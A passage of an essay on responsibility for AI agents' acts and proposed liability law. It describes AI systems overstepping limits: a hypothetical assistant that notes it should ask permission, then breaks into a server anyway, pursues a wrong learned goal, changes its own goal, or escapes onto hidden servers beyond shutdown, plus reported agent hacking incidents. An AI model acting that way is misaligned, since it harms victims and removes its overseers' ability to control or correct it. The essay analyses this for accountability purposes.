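| Breaks into a server (forbidden means) | Partly fails: serves Alice's goal but breaks her limit | Holds before the task; probably fails at midnight | Fails: it noted that it should ask, then went ahead | Holds only if someone was in a position to understand the risk and that they would answer for it |
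| Books a class in another town (wrong learned goal) | Fails | Holds if someone notices: Alice can cancel, and Company Y can retrain it | Fails, even for bookings that turned out right | Fails unless someone could have found out what it had learned |
| Gives Alice's place to a stranger (revised final goal) | Fails | Holds while someone can switch it off | Fails: it follows its own view of who should get the place | Probably fails, unless someone could have understood that its goal might change |
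| Keeps booking after Alice has moved abroad (nobody can stop it) | Holds at first; fails once she moves | Fails | Fails: her reasons changed, but its behaviour didn't | Can still hold for whoever released it |

The critic needs an output that fails both the purpose condition and the control condition, so the objection depends on what counts as control. If control only requires that somebody could have changed the system beforehand, even the assistant on the hidden servers meets the condition, but so does everything people make. If it requires that somebody be able to step in at the moment of the act, any of these assistants fails the condition while everyone is asleep, but so does a well-behaved assistant making a routine booking at midnight.

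Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest a better answer. They think people can control a machine that is distant in space or time, but only if it keeps responding to the relevant reasons. On this account, Alice controls the routine midnight booking because the assistant would have acted differently if she had wanted something different. Her earlier instructions give her no such control over the booking in another town, which she could cancel only after it was made, and only if she noticed it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the related point that a human supervisor isn't necessarily effective, particularly if the system works faster and on a larger scale than people can.

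So the objection seems to succeed, even without an unstoppable machine. A wrong learned goal is enough to produce outputs that serve nobody's purpose and that nobody controls in a sense that matters. The break-in is a less clear case because it did serve one of Alice's goals. But the objection applies only to the claim that AI outputs always belong to someone's action. Someone may still be responsible for them, since tracing can hold when the other three conditions fail.

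### Does it help that people chose the training?

A defender can reply that the assistant's odd goal still comes from people, because Company Y decided to reward confirmation emails and nobody else gave it that goal.

But parents can raise a burglar without wanting burglaries, and a firm can likewise train an assistant that pursues something the firm doesn't want. Imagine a second firm that does want confirmations, perhaps because it earns a commission on each one and doesn't care which classes its customers attend. It might train its assistant exactly as the first firm did and get the same behaviour, but only the second firm's assistant would be doing what its firm wanted. So we can't tell from the training choices alone whose purpose the behaviour serves.

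The reply is stronger as an argument about responsibility. If Company Y's engineers could have foreseen that an assistant rewarded for emails might learn to pursue emails, they bear responsibility for the bad bookings.

### Can a system change its own final goal?

Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it can work without human guidance toward a goal someone has set. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, uses the word in Kant's sense, to mean the ability to decide one's own goal. He argues that a general AI could have this ability, but he does not claim that anyone could build such a system at the time.

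He is opposing a view held by Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Omohundro, among others, who have written about the long-term risks of AI. He calls their reasoning the finality argument:

1. A rational agent judges every action by how well it serves the agent's final goal.
2. Changing the final goal would make it less likely that the agent achieves that goal.
3. So a rational agent won't change its final goal.

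In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI's makers tell it to produce paper clips. It becomes vastly more intelligent than people, keeps its goal, and turns the universe into paper clips. The argument also gives some reason for hope, since a machine with the right goal would never stop pursuing it.

An obvious objection to the finality argument is that people often change their goals. Someone may devote years to a political cause and then give it up for her family. Defenders of the argument reply that human minds are a messy product of evolution and mostly never had a single final goal, whereas programmers can give a machine one. A second objection is that it seems unintelligent never to reconsider a goal. Defenders reply that we should not assume a machine would share our sense of what is absurd. Totschnig grants that both replies have some force.

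His own case rests on the claim that an agent's goals depend on what it believes about the world, partly because its beliefs determine what it takes the goal to mean. He borrows an example from Steve Petersen about whether an object counts as a paper clip if there is no paper left to clip and nobody left to clip it. Specifying the exact alloy and shape wouldn't remove the difficulty, because technical terms also depend on theories that may turn out to be wrong. If someone asked us to pursue a goal that mentioned phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, we would have to either give up or work out what that person would have wanted had they known better. A superhuman AI might understand our words in ways that would seem just as strange to us.

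This is persuasive for vague goals like "serve humanity". But Totschnig also says that an agent that reinterprets its goal is, for all practical purposes, deciding for itself what the goal is. That doesn't always follow. A lawyer who discovers that her client meant "my children" to include a stepson has reinterpreted her instructions, and she serves him better as a result. The test, as with tracking, is whether the new reading follows the client's reasons. If Alice's assistant came to think that "a class" could include an online one, but dropped the idea when she objected, it would still be working for her.

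Totschnig also argues that a general AI would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal needs support from some value or principle, so it would adopt a goal that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised, rather than just any goal people gave it. He adds that this holds whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or an agent's own will.

Totschnig calls this argument incontrovertible, but it seems easier to resist than the one about meaning. A football fan can accept that there is no good reason to care whether his club wins and still be miserable every time it loses. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether seeing that a goal is unjustified must weaken one's motivation to pursue it. Totschnig's argument works only if it does so for every general intelligence, including machines whose motivation may work very differently from ours. He could reply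 that a system that kept pursuing a goal it thought groundless would be irrational. Perhaps it would, but that irrationality would not make Bostrom's paper clip maker any less dangerous if it were still very good at making paper clips.

Both sides also tend to picture a goal that somebody has written down. In the kind of training that produced the CoinRun system, nobody writes down the goal the system ends up with, so it may have no written goal to reinterpret or reject. Totschnig contrasts a general AI with machines such as self-driving cars, which can't learn about anything outside traffic. Language models fit neither category neatly. They can discuss phlogiston and Kant at length, but this doesn't show that they would change their goals as a result.

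The dispute matters to the extension view whichever side is right. If the finality argument is correct, a capable system will keep its final goal, even a wrong one it picked up by accident in training. If Totschnig is correct, the system may abandon even the right goal. Popa's claim that an AI system's own goals are always means to its designers' goal would then fail completely, because giving a place to a stranger is not a means to anything Alice or Company Y wanted.

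### Free will

One possible objection is that an act stops being an extension of a person once a machine performs it freely. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that some AI agents already have functional free will. These agents combine a language model with memory, planning and a way to carry out the plans.

Martela builds on List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, which sets three conditions:

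- The system must be an intentional agent, which acts toward goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires.
- It must sometimes have more than one course of action open to it.
- Its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does.

The three conditions don't require a machine to break the laws of nature, and List points out that judges don't require this of people either. Judges distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker, and the conditions make the same distinction. List follows Dennett in testing whether a machine meets them by asking whether we explain its behaviour well when we treat it as an agent that chooses. He adds that success in explaining it this way may only be evidence that the machine has the capacity, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

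According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and a fictional killer drone with the abilities of present-day drones. He concluded that both meet the conditions for free will, and that we have to assume such agents have it if we want to understand and predict them. Alice's assistant would probably qualify too. It was pursuing a goal, it could have waited until morning, and what it did seems to have depended on how it represented the situation.

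*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* rejects claims of this sort. It argues that the free will that matters for responsibility belongs to agents who make commitments and regard their actions as their own. A language model, by contrast, turns inputs into outputs according to probabilities learned from data, and any meaning in those outputs comes from people. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* criticizes List more narrowly, arguing that his framework conflates functional autonomy with something more.

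The appeal to probabilities isn't very convincing by itself. List quotes Dennett's remark that each of us is made of trillions of cells, each a mindless mechanism. If a mechanical description of the parts ruled out choice by the whole, people couldn't choose either. The point about commitments is stronger. When a friend promises to check with you and then doesn't, she owes you an explanation and perhaps an apology, and she knows it. The assistant can produce an apology, but it probably doesn't owe one.

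Martela accepts part of this, since he says that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. But his university's page says that responsibility "may move from the AI developer to the AI agent itself". He is more careful in ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, where he compares a drone to a dog that attacks a child. We blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner must still teach it to behave or keep it out of situations where it can misbehave. Similarly, we can blame the drone, but "the developer still carries the main responsibility".

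Hedlund (2020), in *När maskiner fattar beslut* ("When machines make decisions"), reaches a similar view through a different argument. She finds that arguments based only on what a machine can do may imply that it is responsible, while philosophical accounts of autonomy and agency rule this out. She concludes that people must always answer for a machine's decisions unless the machine is conscious.

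The outcome of this argument may not matter much for the extension view. An assistant that books the right class has as much functional free will as one that breaks into a server, so free will can't be what separates ordinary outputs from disconnected ones. Almost everyone accepts that human employees have free will, yet a sale that a shop assistant makes is still the shop's sale. If Martela is right, the tool version of the view has a problem, because tools don't make choices, but the supervised-collaborator version is consistent with his claim.

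### When nobody can stop it

The supervised-collaborator version has more trouble with the assistant on the hidden servers. Nyholm's account covers only machines that people can control or update. He concedes that people could conceivably lose control of advanced robots, that those robots couldn't sensibly be described as our collaborators, and that in such cases "genuine responsibility-gaps do appear". He thinks these cases need their own theory, and that worries about them shouldn't shape what we say about cars and weapons that we can control.

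That is a reasonable division of labour, but it means his version of the extension view doesn't cover the most worrying cases. He may also concede too much about responsibility. His own example of the randomising device shows that people can be responsible for harm they couldn't control. He thinks a machine with significant agency might be different, but the vicious soldier put in charge of prisoners has significant agency too, and we still blame the officer who gave him the job.

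This suggests that the best defense of human responsibility is that people remain responsible for creating and releasing a system even after they lose control of it. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, supports this by distinguishing strong control, which is full and direct, from weak control, which may be partial or indirect. On his reading, Matthias finds a responsibility gap because he requires strong control. Khomkhunsorn thinks weak control is enough for blame, as it is for the drunk driver, and that people who put AI in charge of cars or weapons can foresee the danger. He adds that building a system we couldn't control at all would be hard to justify.

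One principle seems to support the opposite conclusion. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. This is a good rule for deciding how much to ask of Alice. But if we apply it only to the control people have now, Company Y would stop being responsible as soon as its assistant escaped, and a company could avoid responsibility by throwing away the off switch. We should also count the control the company had when it decided to release the system.

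The same goes for understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots who rely on a system that steers aircraft away from collisions. Pilots should check, or have others check, that their equipment will let them do what they ought to do. But they can't inspect everything, so designers must make such checks possible. If Company Y builds an assistant that nobody can inspect, it can't fairly claim it had no way of knowing what the assistant would do.

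Responsibility for release has limits, though. Suppose Company Y tested its assistant for a year, brought in outside reviewers and installed a reliable off switch, but a thief stole a copy and removed the switch. The thief would then bear most of the responsibility. If the assistant instead escaped through a flaw that no reasonable test would have found, Khomkhunsorn would call the resulting harm blameless, like the death of a pedestrian who runs out in front of a careful driver. This answer, like Köhler's similar one, is easier to accept for one accident than for an assistant that goes on harming people for ten years.

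Hedlund asks whether systems that improve themselves open a real responsibility gap or only blur responsibility among developers, distributors, users and policymakers. It could be either. She also distinguishes blame for the past from responsibility for the future, and notes that someone with the power to improve a bad situation may have a duty to do so regardless of their part in causing it. For example, the firm that unknowingly rents servers to Alice's assistant did nothing wrong, but it should probably switch them off once it finds out.

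None of this makes the assistant's later acts extensions of the people who released it. If someone releases rats on an island, and twenty years later they have eaten every seabird's eggs, he is responsible for the loss of the birds, but eating the eggs was not his act.

### Excuses and blind spots

Some people resist describing AI systems as independent because they worry about how companies will use the description. Rehak's warning about loose talk of machines as agents is one example. The worry has some basis in psychology. Khomkhunsorn cites research by Cummings on the "moral buffer" that automation creates, which lets people distance themselves from what they have done. He thinks the serious responsibility gaps arise when people don't experience a system's results as their own, and so don't feel obliged to explain them or take steps to prevent the next harm.

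This is a good reason to be careful about how we talk, especially to the people who run these systems. But the excuse is poor even if the description is true. If someone lets his dog off the lead in a playground and then says it has a mind of its own, he has admitted the reason he should have kept it on the lead. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tried this excuse in 2026.

The opposite charge is that calling AI systems extensions of people hides misalignment. Totschnig uses "maquinamorphize" to mean picturing a future AI as a machine like today's programs, which blindly carry out their tasks. He accuses believers in the finality argument of this, but the charge applies at least as well to the tool version of the extension view. Suppose Company Y thinks of its assistant as an instrument that carries out its customers' wishes. When Alice complains about the class in another town, the company will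 probably look for a bug or an unclear instruction. It may take the forty correct bookings as proof that the assistant's goal matches hers, as the makers of the wolf classifier might have done with its correct answers before anyone noticed the snow.

This is partly a claim about how engineers behave, so establishing it would take evidence about engineers. The extension view could also have the opposite effect. A company that expects to be held responsible for everything its assistant does has a strong motive to find out what goals the assistant is pursuing.

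The charge is fairest against anyone who assumes that machine behaviour is guaranteed to match human purposes. If AI always gets its motivation from people, as Noller held in 2024, checking whether a particular system has acquired a goal nobody wanted seems to have little point. A defender who thinks the match has to be achieved, and can fail, has good reason to check. Company Y could start by giving its assistant a choice between the class a customer asked for, which takes a day to confirm, and one she doesn't want, which is confirmed immediately.

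## Proposed rules for harms no person intended

After a break-in like the one in Alice's story, the cloud provider might have no one to sue for hacking, because no one intended to hack it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts think American law may not cover rogue agents. If victims can't win, relying on lawsuits won't do much to keep AI safe.

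At a Senate hearing on the Hugging Face attack, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published reports. He said the result would read like a criminal indictment that contained the defendant's confession (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Ohm is right, but the swap adds intent, which the real case lacks, because employees who did those things would have meant to break in.

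Lawmakers could make the same swap in a statute by treating the agent's act as a person's, or they could write a rule that works even if the act was nobody's. Most current proposals take the second approach, which makes them easier to defend because they don't depend on the extension view.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced this bill on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises its two main rules:

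- Operators, who run AI agents, would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking.
- Developers would be liable, in criminal as well as civil cases, if they fail to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack.

The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers who commit or attempt hacking offences. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time". The bill was still a proposal on 9 November, when the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) considered what would follow "if it passes".

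The existing statute has a clause about recklessness, which roughly means going ahead despite a known serious risk. But as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains, the clause covers reckless damage only when the person who caused it had intentionally entered a computer without authorisation.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted in the article about Ohm, thinks AI companies may already meet the existing standard, because once agents have hacked people a second time, their makers can't say they didn't know it could happen. This seems to stretch "knowing" too far. A delivery firm with a thousand drivers knows that some of them will speed this year, but it doesn't know that a particular driver is speeding at a particular moment, or intend it. Federal prosecutors have to show that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Past incidents are much better evidence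 of recklessness, which the new bill would punish.

The bill's rule for developers applies even if the break-in wasn't the developer's act. If a nightclub owner chains the fire exits shut and people die in a fire, we punish him for chaining the exits, whoever started the fire. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, so under this rule it could hardly deny knowing that they might hack something. It could still argue that its safeguards were reasonable, because it had a good reason for switching off the usual ones and had tried to seal the test off from the internet.

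The rule for operators is less clear, because MeriTalk's summary describes the agent as the one acting recklessly. Perhaps software can't be reckless in the legal sense, and the rule would never apply. If it can, Alice could be liable under a hacking statute, even though she was only trying to get into a class. She knowingly ran the assistant, and it noted that the break-in called for her permission and went ahead without it, which looks a lot like recklessness.

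Hawley's own description avoids this result. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Alice did not do that, since she kept telling her assistant to ask first. The final wording should make clear that the recklessness must be the operator's. It should also specify whether "operator" includes individuals like Alice or only businesses like Company Y.

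The main objection to the bill is that it would make criminals of people who meant no harm. Keith (2026) reports in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* that participants at a congressional panel in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. The bill doesn't assume this, but it comes close to punishing ordinary carelessness. An engineer who never got round to reading a colleague's memo about hacking had "reason to know" what it contained. She may deserve to lose her job, but prison seems excessive, as it would be under most of the retributive theories that Danaher considers.

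Congress could reserve prison for people who actually knew about the danger, but the rules on compensation should still cover those who had "reason to know." Otherwise, a company could avoid liability by never testing whether its agents can hack.

Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, wouldn't expect a charge under the current statute. But he isn't sure that amending it would help, since hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. This looks like a drafting problem, because a rule against recklessly running software that breaks into other people's computers would cover AI agents without mentioning them.

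### Paying without fault

Hawley has also said that AI companies should follow the principle "if you break it, you pay for it". That describes strict liability, a simpler rule than the one in his bill. Under strict liability, even the most careful developer or operator pays for the harm its system causes. The victim must prove that the system caused the harm, but not that anyone was reckless or that the harmful act was the company's own.

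Politicians don't always distinguish strict liability from liability for carelessness. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, describes Hawley as pushing for strict developer liability. But the AI LEAD Act, a product-liability bill that he and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, includes liability for "failure to exercise reasonable care", a phrase from negligence law, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025).

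The economic case for strict liability is that it makes developers account for harm to others when they decide how much to spend on safety. Suppose a developer's agent has a 5% chance each year of breaking into someone's system and doing $100 million of damage. Monitoring the agent costs $1 million a year and cuts the chance to 2%. Having staff approve its risky actions as well costs another $2 million a year and cuts the chance to 1%. The expected annual damage is the chance of a break-in multiplied by $100 million.

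| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected damage | Developer's expected total if it pays for all damage | Developer's expected total if it has only $20 million to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| Monitoring | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million | $1.4 million |
| Monitoring and approval | $3 million | $1 million | $4 million | $3.2 million |

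If the developer never has to pay for damage, it has no financial reason to take precautions. If it pays for all the damage, monitoring is its cheapest option. It won't pay for the approval step, and it shouldn't, because that step costs $2 million and prevents only $1 million of expected damage.

This partly answers *Reason*'s complaint that liability bills would make companies waste time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools. A company that pays for the harm it causes, and no more, has no reason to buy precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. The complaint is stronger when a product does a lot of good that its maker can't charge for. If a free AI agent helps thousands of small charities with their accounts, strict liability might lead its maker to withdraw it even though the benefits exceed the damage.

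A negligence rule could also get the developer to monitor its agent, provided a court would consider it careless not to. But then the victims would bear the remaining $2 million of expected damage. The court would also have to know which precautions were worth taking, and the company's engineers are likely to know this much better than a judge. Strict liability gives the engineers a reason to use what they know.

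The last column of the table shows where the incentive fails. A developer with only $20 million can't lose more than that, however much damage its agent does. Monitoring would save it an expected $600,000 in damages but cost $1 million, so it does better by taking no precautions and risking bankruptcy. In this example, monitoring saves a developer money only if it has more than about $33 million to lose. This is a serious limitation because even a very small company's agent can do enormous damage.

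Compulsory insurance is one remedy. If the developer must carry $100 million of cover, an insurer will want at least $5 million a year to insure an unmonitored agent and about $2 million to insure a monitored one. The developer then saves $3 million in premiums by spending $1 million on monitoring, so it has the same reason to monitor as a developer rich enough to pay for the harm itself. But this works only if the insurer can check that the monitoring is really happening. If every developer pays the same premium, monitoring doesn't reduce this developer's premium, and it may be even less careful than it was without insurance because the insurer will pay for the harm.

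Keith reports that the October panel discussed borrowing from the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on insurance and liability for nuclear power. The act requires the operator of a large reactor to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the operators of all such reactors contribute to a shared fund, and the law caps what they owe in total. An AI version might require every big developer to carry insurance and to contribute when another developer's agent causes a catastrophe. That would give OpenAI and Anthropic a financial interest in each other's safety.

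AI risks are harder to pool than fire risks. The panel's experts pointed out that the technology is changing quickly and that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. A fire insurer can afford to rebuild one house because the other houses in town are probably fine. If a hundred companies run agents on the same model, and that model learned a harmful behavior in training, they may all need to claim in the same week.

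A cap also brings back the problem in the table's last column, since developers have no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap. But a cap of $10 billion, say, would still be much better than a limit set by the $20 million a company has.

Contracts could also weaken these incentives. According to Dickinson Wright, a large AI provider has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If developers were strictly liable but could pass the full cost to their customers, the companies best placed to retrain a model would have less reason to do it.

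### Telling agents apart

All of these rules assume that the victim can find out whose agent caused the harm, which can be hard. In May 2026 somebody used hundreds of packages to attack RubyGems, a public software registry. According to Dickinson Wright, independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI said it was investigating. An agent that chose names without such a clue might be much harder to trace.

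In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a worse case. In 2030 you ask an AI assistant to speed up your home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI knocks on your door because your network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The open-source agents no longer exist, the other systems deny exceeding their instructions, and the logs list a version of the assistant that nobody will claim.

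Arbel and colleagues say the law needs two kinds of identity for AI agents. Thin identity connects each AI action to a human principal, the person or company the AI acts for. Banks similarly check their customers' identities to catch money launderers. Thick identity divides AIs into separate, lasting agents, each with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the right one.

Congress is already considering a modest step toward thin identity. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a House bill that would have NIST, a federal standards agency, write standards to help companies identify the agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them". The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, which probably isn't enough because, as Arbel and colleagues point out, everyone who uses AI agents has some reason to prefer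 that nobody can trace them.

Thin identity fits the extension view fairly well, since it links the output to a person. But Arbel and colleagues think that holding principals accountable isn't enough. The principal may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. Even a principal who can pay often won't know what goals the AI has, and can't check its every decision without losing the time the AI was supposed to save. They ask us to imagine that a Wal-Mart employee goes on a killing spree and the law can punish only Wal-Mart. The company may have had no way to foresee the killings, while the employee could have chosen not to commit them.

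Comparing AI agents to employees works well for a business that uses somebody else's agent, but less well for developers. A developer chooses how to train its model and can keep changing it, whereas an employer had no control over how its employees were raised. Making developers pay for the harm their systems cause should therefore prevent more harm than making employers pay for the harm their employees cause. It still wouldn't prevent all of it, as long as a system can learn a goal that its developer had no good way to detect.

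Arbel and colleagues propose the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, to put pressure on the AIs themselves. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. It would be owned by people and run by AIs. The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, which the manager would need to sign contracts or spend the A-corp's money. The manager could give other AIs limited permissions.

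The certificate takes care of thin identity, because the law would require every A-corp to have identifiable human owners. Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself:

1. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and it would get them through an A-corp.
2. So the AIs that run an A-corp have good reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals.
3. A-corps that share control carelessly will waste their resources and go out of business.
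4. The ones that survive will therefore act like single agents with coherent goals. They will avoid causing harm because paying damages would leave them with less to spend on those goals.

This proposal makes clever use of the instrumental convergence thesis. An AI's need for resources, usually a reason to fear it, would give courts something to take away. The proposal also doesn't depend on the AI being conscious. Of these proposals, it moves furthest from the extension view, because it treats the harmful act as the A-corp's own and tries to change its behaviour directly.

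The threat of a fine would deter only AIs that plan ahead. The ExploitGym agents were focused on one test, and some gave up their own chance of passing it to help the others. It's hard to see how the threat of a fine next year would have stopped them. Arbel and colleagues could reply that the AIs in charge of an A-corp would avoid hiring such agents, and that A-corps that did hire them would go bankrupt. But each of those bankruptcies might leave victims with unpaid claims.

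The certificate also works better for contracts than for break-ins, because a seller can refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't present one, but an AI can break into a computer system without presenting one. Investigators might instead trace an attack through the computers it ran on, if the law required AIs to get their computing power through A-corps.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, because he thinks they would be useful mostly for crime. He also worries that they would move to the countries with the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues answer that the United States could cut off AIs that don't comply from its markets and computing power. That would help more against an A-corp trying to sell to Americans than against one trying only to rob them.

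### A system without an owner

An A-corp must have an owner, but some systems may not have one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that looks for funding and pays its own server costs. Its owner dies, it keeps running for years, and then it harms someone. We may find no person responsible for the harm, even though a hosting company might be able to switch the system off in a minute. In the last version of Alice's story, by contrast, nobody could stop the assistant.

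Leibo and colleagues suggest making the system itself answerable. They treat personhood as a bundle of obligations: responsibilities that someone owes to others and rights that others must respect. Societies put these bundles together for practical reasons, and can include some responsibilities or rights without others. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, for example, without anyone claiming that it was conscious. A court could likewise penalise an AI that had no feelings and no right to vote. On this view, it is more useful to ask which obligations it would help to give an AI than whether the AI is really a person.

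One proposal for AI systems without an owner borrows from the law of the sea. A ship can do a lot of damage while its owner is on the other side of the world or hidden behind a chain of companies, so courts can act against the ship itself. They can seize it and, if nobody comes forward to pay the claim, sell it. A court might similarly seize an AI's money or "arrest" its software. The AI would first need an address, such as an entry in a public register, so people could find it.

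The comparison is helpful, but it works best when there is an owner, because seizing a ship puts pressure on whoever wants it back. Nobody would come to claim the dead man's AI, so the victim would get only the money in its account. A ship is also worth a lot of money and can't copy itself elsewhere, as an AI might. Leibo and colleagues could fairly reply that a small payment is better than none, and that stopping the system may matter more to the next victim than money does. A law could also require anyone who sets up a system that can fund itself to leave a deposit for the harm it might do.

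### Could companies hide behind it?

The most serious objection to giving AI systems a legal identity is that it could protect the companies behind them. Suppose Company Y sets up a separate A-corp for every assistant it sells and leaves $500 in each one. When Alice's assistant breaks into the server, the cloud provider wins its case but collects only $500, whereas the developer in the table had $20 million to lose. Company Y blames the A-corp. Air Canada failed with a similar argument, but Company Y would have a certificate to support its claim.

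Arbel and colleagues partly answer this by noting that the A-corp's owners would be identifiable and could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. That would probably make Company Y responsible if it was careless. But it doesn't help the cloud provider if Company Y took reasonable care, which is the kind of case strict liability is meant to cover. The firm that trained the underlying model might not own the A-corp.

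A better reply is that a duty to pay and a limit on what other people have to pay are separate items in the bundle, so a legislature can create the duty without the limit. Seizing a ship, for example, doesn't release its owner from the debt. The law could likewise let victims sue an AI system as well as its developer and operator. It could also require an A-corp to carry insurance before it gets a certificate. Companies would no doubt ask for the limit too, since limited liability is a large part of why people form corporations.

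Letting victims sue an ownerless system could still protect a company from liability, because the company could make the system ownerless on purpose. It could give up its rights in a risky agent the day before release and let the agent earn the money it needs to run. A law that lets victims sue such a system should therefore also let them sue whoever released it.
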